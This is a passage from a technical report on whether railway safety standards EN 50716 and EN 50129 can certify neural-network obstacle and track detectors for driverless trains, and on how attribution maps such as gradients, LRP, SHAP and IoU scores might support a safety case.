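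A justification under clause 4.9 has to begin with a specific requirement, and "explaining the network" is not one. The closest requirement is probably in the rules for component tests. These tests have to confirm that the component performs its intended functions, check how its internal parts interact to do so, and confirm that all its parts are tested. An analysis of what a network responds to could contribute to the check on how the internal parts interact.

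The supplier then needs evidence that the method is effective. Clause 4.9 sets no threshold and prescribes no test, but the supplier could adapt error seeding, which Annex A recommends for SIL 1 to SIL 4. In error seeding, engineers plant known errors in a program and count how many the tests find. Similarly, a supplier could train 20 networks to depend on reflective vests and count how many times the interpretability method finds the fault. If it finds 18, the observed rate is 90%, but with only 20 trials the supplier can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 72%. The supplier would also have to run the method on networks without the fault to count false alarms. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and real faults may be harder to find.

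A method is suitable if it fits the component and its use. A method that works on a small network with clear daylight photographs may fail on a larger one that also processes laser-scanner data. The supplier should test the method on the same type of network as the component uses, with similar images, and state which faults it cannot detect.

Finally, the supplier must show that it applied the method correctly. Assessors check this mainly by inspecting documents, but where appropriate they also consider audits and witness tests. It would help if someone else could repeat the analysis and get the same result. Verification techniques that are themselves easy to analyse are also preferable under the standard, which could count against an interpretability method that relies on a second neural network.

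Even if the justification succeeded, the supplier would still need most of the other evidence. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, dynamic testing is mandatory, so no alternative can replace it. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the component table contains nothing mandatory, but a separate clause requires the supplier to run the complete software under realistic conditions. Interpretability evidence could at most replace something like static analysis or code coverage, and the supplier would then also need a rationale under clause 4.8.

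Clause 4.9 covers only the method of analysis. The machine learning is rated NR, so it needs its own recorded rationale. An assessor could accept the method of analysis and reject the machine learning, or the reverse.

### What class of tool is it?

Interpretability methods are implemented in software, which may contain mistakes. EN 50716 sorts development tools into three classes by the harm such mistakes can do.

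| Class | What the tool does | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Its output does not contribute to the executable software | Text editor |
| T2 | It supports testing or verification. An error can hide a defect but cannot directly create one | Static analyser, coverage tool |
| T3 | Its output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable software or its data | Compiler |

An interpretability tool resembles a T2 tool. If it wrongly reports that a detector responds to a person's shape when the detector actually responds to their vest, the fault stays hidden, but the detector is no worse than before. CENELEC supports this reading by generally placing provers and model checkers, which also analyse a design without producing it, in T2.

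For a T2 tool at SIL 1 or above, the supplier has to:

- choose a tool that suits the application
- justify the choice, identifying how the tool's output could be wrong and how the project avoids or handles such errors
- have a specification or manual that defines the tool's behaviour and the limits on its use
- make sure that the team uses only justified versions, and justify each new one

The second duty is the harder one for interpretability tools to meet. The supplier would have to list errors such as a map that highlights the wrong part of an image, or an answer that changes when someone repeats the analysis. The supplier could handle these errors by comparing the tool's output with that of another tool that works on a different principle. The standard lists such diversity among the ways to show that a T3 tool's output is correct, and allows the same evidence for T2 tools.

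T2 tools do not automatically need the full evidence of correct output that T3 tools do, so the classification significantly affects the supplier's workload. The classification also depends on how the supplier uses the tool. If an engineer reads a report about vests and decides to collect more training images, the tool is acting much like a static analyser whose warnings a programmer follows up. If the training program automatically uses the tool's output to adjust the network, that output contributes to the executable software and the tool belongs in T3. If the tool runs on the train in service, perhaps to reject detections with an implausible explanation, the supplier has to develop it as part of the operational software, because it is no longer a development tool.

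Meeting the T2 requirements would not show that the method works. An attribution map is an image meant to show which parts of the input most influenced a network's output. A program can calculate the map exactly as its manual describes, and the map may still mislead people about what the network relies on. The tool rules mainly cover mistakes in the program, so the justification under clause 4.9 has to cover the method. This distinction hardly matters for a coverage tool, because everyone agrees on what it means for a test to run a line of code.

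### The safety case

EN 50716 deals with the software alone, while the safety case under EN 50129 covers the complete system. NEN's text of the 2018 edition divides the safety case into six parts:

1. a definition of the system, with exact version numbers
2. a report on quality management
3. a report on safety management
4. the technical safety report
5. references to the safety cases of other systems on which this one depends
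6. a conclusion arguing that the system is adequately safe under stated conditions

The technical safety report contains the evidence about the design, again in six sections.

| Section | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Introduction | The design and the technical principles on which its safety relies |
| Correct functional operation | How the system meets its requirements when no random fault is present |
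| Effects of faults | How it stays safe after hardware faults, and how technical measures reduce the risk from remaining systematic faults |
| External influences | How it copes with the specified climatic, mechanical and electrical conditions, and with unauthorised access |
| Safety-related application conditions | Rules and limits that installers, operators and maintainers must follow |
| Safety qualification tests | Results of tests under operational conditions |

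Interpretability evidence could go in several places in this report. If a network misses a person while all the hardware is working, the failure falls under the section on correct functional operation. That section contains the results of software validation, which could include an analysis of the network. The section on faults has to explain the defence against systematic faults, so evidence about whether two different detectors miss the same things would belong there.

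Interpretability evidence may be easiest to use in the application conditions. Suppose an analysis, confirmed by tests, shows that a detector depends on reflective vests. The supplier could restrict the train to depots where everyone on the track wears one. EN 50129 requires each such condition to relate to at least one hazard, to name who must follow it and to make sense without other documents. The depot operator would then have to enforce the vest rule. Showing that such a dependence exists requires less of the method than showing that none does, because one confirmed weakness is enough to justify a restriction.

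The analysis applies only to the exact version identified in the safety case. When a modification could affect safety, the supplier has to repeat the relevant part of the safety life cycle and update the safety case. Retraining a network to detect people without vests would be such a modification. The supplier could not simply carry over the old analysis, because the new network might have a different weakness.

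EN 50129 also distinguishes between safety cases for a generic product, a generic application and a specific application. A supplier might write one for a detector as a product, another for its use on a class of regional lines, and a third for a particular line. Other railways can accept the generic assessments without repeating them, but each specific application needs its own acceptance. To use a detector trained in one country on a line in another, the supplier would therefore have to show that the conditions in its generic safety case also hold on that line.

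An Independent Safety Assessor, a separate role from the software Assessor in EN 50716, examines the safety case. The Independent Safety Assessor may choose the methods, including interviews, audits, analyses and witnessing tests. The railway responsible for using the system then decides whether to accept it, subject to any further legal conditions.

A system may enter service before final approval so that the supplier can complete the safety qualification tests, provided there are suitable precautions and monitoring. The railway and the supplier agree how long these tests last, and have to justify that by how new and complex the system is. For a driverless train with a learned obstacle detector, one precaution would be to keep a driver in the cab.

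## Why trained networks do not fit the software standard

EN 50716 deals with machine learning in one line of Table A.3, which lists techniques for software architecture. CENELEC rates item 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", as Not Recommended (NR) at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at Basic Integrity. The table refers readers to Annex C.3, which briefly explains the difficulties.

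### A rating that works almost as a ban

A supplier may use an NR technique if it records a rationale. Backward recovery, which returns a program to an earlier saved state after a fault, has the same rating, and a supplier could justify it by describing and testing the mechanism. For machine learning, the supplier would have to answer Annex C.3, where CENELEC lists four challenges and states that it is "not yet possible to be confident" that existing techniques or those under development can solve them. The annex is non-binding guidance, but an assessor who accepted the rationale would be disagreeing with the committee that wrote the standard.

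The standard is stricter about traceability, which is highly recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where no rationale can replace it. None of the approved combinations of techniques for software architecture includes machine learning, so the assessor never has to accept it.

The rating goes back to EN 50128:2011, the previous standard for signalling software. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), that standard recognised AI as effective for predicting faults from trends, correcting defects, and supporting maintenance and monitoring, but only at SIL 0, the forerunner of Basic Integrity. It did not recommend AI at higher levels. These uses help keep equipment running, which is very different from watching the track in place of a driver. The 2023 standard kept the rating but gave new reasons that were written with machine learning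 in mind. A draft amendment of April 2026 would restructure those reasons, though CENELEC says it adds no new technical requirements.

Railways are also stricter than industry in general. Milburn and Erskine (2019) note that IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for functional safety, makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and advises against it only at higher levels. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the reasons given in IEC 61508 are that AI may make it harder to achieve correctness, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. The difference at SIL 1 matters for driverless trains because the published integrity objectives for automated driving functions start at that level.

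### The numbers nobody can trace

Most of a learned component fits the standard quite well. CENELEC describes machine learning as three steps: collecting training data, building a model with undetermined parameters, and designing an algorithm to set them. The last two steps are conventional software engineering, so if the function has a SIL, the supplier develops the model and the algorithm to that level. The software platform that runs the trained network can also follow the standard.

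How the train responds to the network's output also fits the standard. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that existing methods are enough to specify, verify and certify how a driverless freight train reacts to an obstacle warning or a failed sensor. However, the parameter values that training produces do not fit the standard, and neither does the data they came from.

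In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel identify resulting problems with traceability, verification and test coverage in aircraft software. Thomas and Conrad apply all three to railways.

Traceability fails because no particular part of the network implements a given requirement. An assessor can trace the Dutch train's half-metre rule to the line of code containing 0.5. There is no such line for a requirement to detect crouching people, because training adjusts the parameters together and each one can affect the output for many different images.

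During verification, people normally review the detailed design for accuracy and consistency. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the detailed design, since programmers can write the code directly from its arithmetic. But nobody can review millions of numbers and judge whether they accurately describe a person. Testing with data sets can partly replace this review, so Thomas and Conrad consider the verification objectives at least partially achievable.

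A supplier might try to avoid both problems by classifying the parameters as configuration data, but would then have to verify them as thoroughly as the program itself, as AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains. Railways already use a great deal of configuration data, such as the tables of local signals, points and routes that adapt a standard interlocking program to a station. In EN 50716, one approved combination for SIL 3 and SIL 4 data consists of tabular specifications, functional tests, checklists and formal design reviews. A reviewer can compare the entry "signal 12 protects points 7" with the track plan, but has nothing to compare with a network parameter of 0.37. Dmitriev and colleagues reject the equivalent approach in aviation because the supplier would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data.

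They still find that a network can meet every objective for Level D aircraft software, the second lowest of five levels, because the objectives for detailed requirements, where traceability fails, do not apply at that level. EN 50716 has a similar step between Basic Integrity and SIL 1. At Basic Integrity, it highly recommends component testing but makes no recommendation for component design specifications, component test specifications or code coverage. From SIL 1 upwards, it highly recommends those as well. The aviation argument would therefore probably work for railway software at Basic Integrity, but not at SIL 1, where the NR rating begins.

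### One test can run almost all the code

A very small network shows why code coverage means so little for learned components. Suppose the network has to detect a person from two numbers between 0 and 1: s, how much an outline resembles a person, and v, how strongly the clothing reflects light. It has two internal units. Each multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

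h₁ = max(0, a₁s + b₁v + c₁)

h₂ = max(0, a₂s + b₂v + c₂)

The network reports a person if h₁ − h₂ is greater than zero. The table shows two versions of the network with the same code but different parameters. One responds to shape and the other to reflective vests.

| | Shape version | Vest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁, b₁, c₁ | 2, 0, −1 | 0, 2, −1 |
| a₂, b₂, c₂ | −2, 0, 1 | 0, −2, 1 |
| Person in a vest (s = 0.9, v = 0.9) | 0.8, person | 0.8, person |
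| Empty track (s = 0.1, v = 0.1) | −0.8, no person | −0.8, no person |
| Person in a dark coat (s = 0.9, v = 0.1) | 0.8, person | −0.8, no person |

The test with the person in a vest runs all the arithmetic. It also covers both outcomes of the rule about negative results, because one unit's result is positive and the other's is negative. Adding the test with the empty track covers both outcomes of the final decision. Together, the two tests achieve complete branch coverage, and the code has no compound conditions to cover. Both versions pass both tests, although one version cannot detect a person in a dark coat.

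In the half-metre example, the Tester had to add a case to achieve coverage, and that case revealed a typing mistake. No line of the network's code deals with coats, so code coverage does not require a test with a dark coat. Larger networks have many more parameters but much the same code, which multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and repeats. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

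Path coverage, the most demanding criterion in EN 50716, fails in a different way because the number of paths depends on how the network is implemented. If the code branches at each unit, a network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) paths, far too many to test. If the processor instead calculates the maximum in a single operation, every image follows the same path, so a single test achieves full coverage.

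Dynamic testing with code coverage is an approved combination for components at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and a network could satisfy it on paper with very few tests. Static analysis would not help much either, because it would find no unreachable code or unset variables in either version of the small network. To keep programs analysable, CENELEC advises few paths and a simple relation between inputs and outputs, but a network's code can easily have few paths without that simple relation.

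The standard allows other coverage criteria if the supplier can justify them. For software designed as models, CENELEC accepts that the usual criteria may not fit and asks for alternatives that cover every part of the model. This is a useful precedent for neural networks, where a supplier could count how many internal units the tests activate. But in the example, the two tests activate both units, so this measure also reaches 100% and the vest version still passes. Thomas and Conrad report that nobody has found a universally accepted measure of structural coverage for learned components.

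The fault is easy to find by reading the parameters, which is the simplest form of interpretability. In the vest version, both weights on s are zero, so the person's shape has no effect. Getting comparable information from a network with millions of parameters requires special methods, and those methods can give wrong results.

### Four challenges and what interpretability could add

Annex C.3 does not mention interpretability. The last column of this table is an inference from its description of the challenges.

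| Challenge in Annex C.3 | Related problem from aviation | How interpretability could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the training data complete and accurate enough | Coverage of requirements | Little: it may point to a gap in the data |
| Verifying software whose structure is "not visible/analysable" | Traceability, code coverage, verification | Directly: it could describe what parts of the network do |
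| Validating a function that training has only approximated | Verification | Partly: it could reveal that the network learned the wrong function |
| Adversarial attacks and missing causality | No direct equivalent | Partly: it could show what causes an output |

The training data must include enough cases to make it unlikely that the system will meet a situation it was not trained on. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying under a tarpaulin. A random sample of 8,835 encounters, the number of images used to train the Dutch network, would have a 41% chance of including no such case. Analysing the trained network could show that it relies on vests, which might lead the team to discover that nearly everyone in the images wore one. The analysis is much less likely to reveal that the tarpaulin case is missing if nobody has thought of it.

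Interpretability has most to offer for verification. Engineers can print every parameter of a network, but they cannot tell from the printout what the parameters do together. As a result, according to CENELEC, they can neither know how much their tests cover nor supplement testing with methods such as static analysis. A reliable description of what each part of the network does could help with both. For example, it could show that one group of units responds to vests, and engineers could then test the network on people with and without them. The difficulty is making the description reliable enough for the assessor to depend on.

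Validation means checking whether the network "has learned the correct function". A network is useful because it generalises from its training examples to images it has never seen, but this also makes it hard to validate. Two networks can give the same output on every test image and still generalise differently, as the shape and vest versions do. Interpretability could distinguish them. But to confirm that a network had learned the correct function, the team would also need to know what that function was, and the training images give only examples of it.

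An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input in order to change the output. Consider a simple detector that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 1% of full brightness, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

That is enough to lower the score from 0.8 to −0.2 and change the result from "person" to "no person", although people would hardly notice the difference in the image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.01, so ordinary image noise is much less dangerous to this detector than a deliberate attack. An analysis might show that the detector adds up thousands of tiny contributions, but the supplier would still have to calculate or test how large a change it can withstand.

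CENELEC says such attacks are possible partly because machine learning finds statistical correlations rather than causal relations. Interpretability can provide some causal information. An analyst can replace a vest with a dark coat in an image, leaving everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. If it does, clothing is one cause of the output. This does not mean the network has learned what makes something a person, which is the causal knowledge that would help it with unfamiliar images.

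Like railway engineers, Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

### Is the problem opacity or a missing specification?

One view is that networks do not fit the standards mainly because people cannot understand them. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) reports that deep learning has no standard route to railway certification and attributes this to non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability. Non-determinism is a weak reason, since a network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image. Limited interpretability is a more serious reason, and Seisenberger and colleagues also point to explainability. They wrote in 2022 that certifying AI-based systems was not generally possible under the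 CENELEC standards.

The other view is that the main obstacle is the lack of requirements. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nobody can establish an algorithm's compliance without standards for the use of AI, and calls for clear and exhaustive requirements. Thomas and Conrad point out that the training data often define the task only implicitly, which can leave the definition ambiguous, biased or incomplete. This problem is deeper, because a committee could write rules for using AI without solving it. If the task definition is the real obstacle, understanding the network might not help, because the assessor would have nothing to compare the network with.

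Suppose a network calculates stopping distances from a train's speed and deceleration. A formula specifies the correct answer, so engineers could quickly test 1,250 speeds with 100 decelerations, or 125,000 combinations, and add tests between those values if necessary. They could gain considerable confidence in the network without understanding its parameters. Opacity is therefore not always a serious obstacle, although it matters more for networks that process camera images, because there are far too many possible images to test this way.

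The reverse case is a learned rule that people can read but have no specification for, such as "report a person if the object is taller than 0.8 m and narrower than 1 m". Any reviewer can see that this rule would miss a crouching child or someone lying across the rails. Reading the rule is useful even without a written definition of a person, because reviewers know more about people than they could put in a specification. But after fixing those two faults, the team could not tell from the rule alone whether others remained.

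For obstacle detection, the missing specification is probably a greater barrier to approval than the network's opacity. It also limits testing, because someone has to decide which people, objects and conditions the tests should include. Replacing analysis with extensive testing to get around opacity would not solve this problem. Opacity adds to it by removing one way to find faults that the tests missed. Interpretability could help find some of those faults, but finding faults does not show that none remain.

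Thomas and Conrad suggest making the specification more detailed by dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, into very small parts called micro-ODDs. One example is a person lying on straight track in the rain at dusk. Five characteristics with four values each would give 1,024 combinations. The team could then check whether the training data represent each combination and whether the network performs well in it. This would help with coverage of requirements, but only for characteristics someone had thought to include.

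Micro-ODDs also provide requirements specific enough to trace. Interpretability methods would then have to identify the parts of the network that help to meet each one. Thomas and Conrad expect this to solve the traceability problem at least partly, but not the problem of structural coverage. They estimate that, with such measures and good training data, a single learned component might reach something like Basic Integrity, or perhaps an initial level of safety integrity. For anything higher, they would add protection outside the network, such as a different kind of detector or a conventional program that checks its output.

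## Attribution maps and what they show about a rail detector

Reading the weights was enough to find the fault in the two-unit network. For a camera network, engineers usually start from one image and look for the pixels that most affected one output. The result is an attribution map, also called a saliency map.

In a keynote on safe.trAIn, Zeller said that explaining a whole perception system end to end is not feasible, and proposed methods such as attribution maps for its separate components. However, different attribution methods calculate different kinds of influence.

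### Gradients

Let f be the network's score for an answer such as "person", and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The simplest map shows the gradient,

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes when pixel i gets brighter and all the others stay the same. Software can calculate the gradients for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, so the map costs little.

In the two-unit example, the shape version reduces to f = 2s − 1 and the vest version to f = 2v − 1. The shape version has a gradient of 2 for shape and 0 for clothing, and the vest version has the reverse. Both versions passed the same two tests with complete branch coverage, but the gradient at a single test image distinguishes them.

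Real networks are harder because the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the score is f = min(1, 2s), which rises until s reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. For a clear outline with s = 0.9, the gradient is zero, although s alone determines the score. A method called integrated gradients, on which *XRAI* (2019) builds, avoids this by changing the input gradually from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the real image x:

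IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x).

Starting from s = 0, the gradient is 2 for the first five ninths of the path and 0 after that, so the result is 0.9 × 2 × 5/9 = 1, the full score. However, attribution depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for a black pixel, which on a railway at dusk could be part of someone's coat, so that pixel gets no attribution however the network uses it.

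Grad-CAM is a gradient method that works on a coarser grid. It takes the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected, weights each by its average gradient and adds them up. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues (2025) considered it for safe.trAIn in Fraunhofer's final report, *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr*. They found it easy to implement but limited to explaining one input at a time.

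The grid can be too coarse for distant track. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 1,435 mm between the rails covers about 14 pixels at 100 m. If each grid cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, the full width of the track fits into one cell, so the map cannot show whether the network responded to the rails or to the ballast between them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network until it reaches the pixels. Each unit has a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among the units that fed it in proportion to what they contributed:

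Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Under the conservation rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x).

If the score is 0.8, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to 0.8, apart from any share that goes to the constants inside the units. This rule fixes only the total, so a program that gave each of 10,000 pixels a relevance of 0.00008 would satisfy it and explain nothing.

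The basic formula can also give extreme results when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a unit whose relevance is 1. The contributions sum to 0.1, so the formula assigns the inputs relevances of 30 and −29. Researchers therefore use variants of the formula. The ε-rule makes the denominator larger by a constant ε. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β, where α − β = 1.

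| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2.9 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic formula | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 2.73 | −2.64 | 0.09 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Wagner's (2024) master's thesis on the quality of saliency maps compared the last three variants. As the table shows, these variants can produce quite different maps from the same network and image, and here the ε-rule loses more than 90% of the relevance. A supplier who wants to use LRP as evidence should choose the rule before seeing any maps, so that it can't try several rules and submit the best-looking map.

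### Changing the image

Perturbation methods hide or alter part of the image and measure what happens to the score. The influence of a region r is then

Δᵣ = f(x) − f(x without r).

Hiding one region of an image at a time is close to an ordinary experiment, but it can miss regions that the detector relies on. Suppose a track detector needs to see only one rail to recognise the track. Hiding either rail alone changes nothing because the other is still visible, so each rail gets an influence of zero, even though hiding both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

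SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, deals with this by averaging over all the orders in which the regions could appear. If the left rail appears first, it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it appears second, the score is already 1. Its influence is therefore

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5,

and the right rail gets the other half. An image with 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so the software has to estimate from a sample. Weiß and colleagues describe SHAP as very demanding to compute. They also object that it builds an approximate model of the network whose own explanations are not explainable.

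Removing a region from an image also leaves a gap that has to be filled. If a grey rectangle fills it, the network's score may fall because the training images contained no grey rectangles on the track. Filling the gap with realistic ballast or grass helps, but the result then depends partly on the fill chosen.

### The safe.trAIn track detector

Engineers on safe.trAIn used a saliency map to examine a track segmentation network, which decides for every pixel whether it belongs to the track. Later parts of the system need this result to determine whether an object is in the train's path. If the network outlines the wrong track, the system may ignore an obstacle that another network has correctly detected.

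A segmentation network produces a score for each pixel, so an analyst must first decide which scores to explain. One common choice is to add up the "track" scores over a set of pixels A:

f_A(x) = Σ f_track,p(x), for all pixels p in A.

If A is the whole track, the map will probably highlight the track to some extent, because segmentation networks rely heavily on the area around each pixel. A good overlap is therefore less impressive here than for a network that gives one answer for the whole image. Attribution methods for segmentation are also less mature than those for classification, and Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) describe them as relatively neglected in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*.

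Zeller states the aim as finding out "what portion of the network's 'attention' goes to the track". The team computed the saliency map, kept only the pixels above a threshold and compared them with the correctly labelled track. The measure was intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them.

Suppose the map highlights 1,000 pixels, the track covers 1,500 and the two areas share 600. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 600 = 1,900 pixels, so the IoU is 600/1,900, or 0.32. The share of highlighted pixels that lie on the track is 600/1,000, or 60%, which is a more direct answer to the team's question than the IoU.

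The keynote gives the method modest aims: to measure visual similarity, provide a baseline for later development, "spark discussion" and give people something concrete for exploring how such methods might support a safety argument. In Siemens Mobility's final report, Meller and colleagues describe the same procedure but go much further, crediting saliency maps with a decisive role in the safety argument and in complying with regulations.

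Neither account of the procedure gives an IoU score. Meller and colleagues illustrate it with example maps, but an assessor could not tell from these how often the highlight lay in the right place. On this evidence, Zeller's description is more convincing. In Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences' final report on the project, Geerkens and Sieberichs (2025) call LRP and related maps building blocks for a safety argument. They also combined LRP with QI², which measures how complex the relation between inputs and outputs is in a data set.

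### Why there is no pass mark

Both figures depend on the threshold. The next table continues the example, with invented counts for an image of 40,000 pixels.

| Pixels highlighted | Shared with the track | Portion on the track | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 170 | 85% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1,450 | 15% | 0.14 |

The map is the same in every row. With a strict threshold, a large share of the highlighted area lies on the track, but the IoU is low because that area covers so little of the track. Relaxing the threshold first raises the IoU and then lowers it. A supplier could therefore correctly report either 85% on the track or an IoU of 0.11 for the same network and image.

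The IoU also penalises some sensible behaviour. Suppose the rails make up 15% of the pixels labelled as track, and a network relies only on them. Every highlighted pixel lies on the track, but the IoU cannot exceed 0.15. A network that responds to the whole track bed could score much higher, though many railway engineers would be happier with the one that relies on the rails.

A low score may still be well above chance. In the example, the track covers 3.75% of the image, so 1,000 random pixels would have an IoU of about 0.015. A fixed triangle is a harder and more useful comparison. The track usually appears in the lower middle of a forward-facing camera's image, so a triangle drawn there would overlap with it in many images without using the network. A supplier should report the triangle's score next to the map's, especially for curves and junctions, where the triangle overlaps less with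 the track.

The project had no accepted target value. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, explain that thresholds for such metrics require expert judgement, because it may be unclear how a given AI problem affects the safety of the whole system. They recommend a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. Adding more metrics doesn't solve this, since Weiß and colleagues found no established way to judge how many are enough for a property such as explainability.

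Relating the IoU score to failures would be one way to give it meaning. Suppose a detector outlines the wrong track in 1% of all test images, but in 30% of those with the lowest IoU. A low IoU would then be a useful warning, and the team could choose a threshold from the data. If wrong outlines were equally common at all scores, IoU would have little to do with safety, however reasonable the maps looked.

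### What a good score supports

A good score supports the limited claim that, in these images, the output depended mainly on the right region. This is evidence against the network having used a timestamp in the corner of the picture or a line of masts beside the railway.

Some evidence also suggests that attribution maps can locate objects well. *From Explanations to Segmentation* (2022) describes a network trained only to sort whole images into two classes. The researchers used LRP to find the pixels behind each decision and turned them into outlines. The results were comparable to those of dedicated segmentation networks, although the training data included no object outlines.

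With enough images, a supplier could make a statistical claim about the maps. If the highlight lay mainly on the track in all of 300 independent images, the supplier could be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 99% of similar images. This figure resembles safe.trAIn's 1% target for missed obstacles, but it does not measure how often the detector is right.

The claim also does not extend to images from other conditions, because a map made in sunshine does not show what the network will use in snow. Safe.trAIn treated unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem. The University of Magdeburg's final report describes a detector for such inputs that combines a neural network with human-readable rules.

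A good score also does not show why the region mattered, which is the more serious limitation for detecting people. Suppose a person covers 1,000 pixels and their reflective vest covers 300 of them. A map for a network that responds only to vests highlights those 300 pixels. A map for a network that responds to shape might highlight a band of 600 pixels along the person's outline, with half of the band just outside the person.

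| | Portion on the person | IoU with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vest network | 100% | 0.30 |
| Shape network | 50% | 0.23 |

The vest network does better on both measures, although it would miss a trespasser in a dark coat. An engineer who looked at the map might well notice the bright vest and try the same picture with a coat. The map would then have given the engineer a useful reason to suspect the network, even though the score was misleading. Whether people do find such faults with maps is a question for experiments, and concept tests address more directly why the network responds as it does.

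Attribution maps are also hard to use for people the detector missed, because many methods start from something the network has detected. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* describes a vehicle's detector that uses camera and laser-scanner data. The paper's maps come from attention weights, which control how strongly each possible detection draws on each piece of data. The software first discards possible detections below a confidence threshold, so if the detector scores a person on the road below that threshold, nothing about that person enters the map.

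For a safety case, missed detections matter most. When the detector misses a person in a labelled test image, an analyst can compute the gradient of the low "person" score at the place where the person stood. This might show, for example, that the network treated the person's legs as part of a fence. In service, images have no labels, so nobody would know where to compute the gradient.

### Whether the map reflects the network

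An attribution map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. People expect to see the rails highlighted in a picture of a track, and an ordinary edge filter would highlight them too.

One way to check whether a map reflects what the network learned is to replace the trained parameters with random numbers and make the map again. The new network has learned nothing, so the map ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the layers in turn from the output backwards. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because it produced much the same map as before.

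Some forms of LRP have a similar weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps from many such methods did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. The αβ-rule with α = 1 shows how this can happen, because it passes back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has a left and a right unit, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit on the same side in the layer below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the difference between left and right shrinks from 1 to 0.2 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.0003 after five. Relevance that starts on the right ends up spread in nearly the same way, so the maps for "person" and "no person" look almost the same.

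Critics of the randomisation test have a good case. Even a random network passes edges on from layer to layer, so a correct map of it may still contain edges. A method that produced pure noise would give a different map every time and pass. The test is therefore better for rejecting methods than for confirming them. A supplier could still easily run it on the actual component, which would at least rule out the worst methods.

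Wagner instead compared maps from before and after an adversarial attack, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much highlight would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. If the model's answer changes but the map stays much the same, Wagner takes this as a sign that the map has little explanatory value.

This check can reject a correct map. The simple detector in the earlier attack example only adds up weighted pixels, so the gradient for each pixel is its weight. The distance between the gradient maps before and after the attack is therefore zero, even though the map shows exactly how the detector works. An unchanged map is a reason to investigate further, and in this case the investigation would find no fault with the method.

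Deletion tests are more direct. The analyst hides the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Suppose hiding the top 5% lowers a track score from 0.9 to 0.3, while hiding a random 5% lowers it only to 0.8. The network's score apparently depends on the highlighted pixels. Critics reply that the unnatural holes in the image may have caused the fall. Random pixels are a poor control because they are scattered, while the highlighted ones usually form a block. It is fairer to hide a block of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and to repeat the test with different ways of filling the hidden area.

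*XRAI* proposes a curve for measuring a map's quality and a sanity check that perturbs the input. Such results would help a supplier justify a method's effectiveness, as clause 4.9 of EN 50716 requires. They would apply only to the network and images tested.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can both pass such tests and still highlight different pixels. For the score min(1, 2s) with s = 0.9, the gradient is 0, but removing the outline (s = 0) lowers the score from 1 to 0. Both results are correct, but an assessor who saw only these two numbers might conclude that at least one method was wrong.

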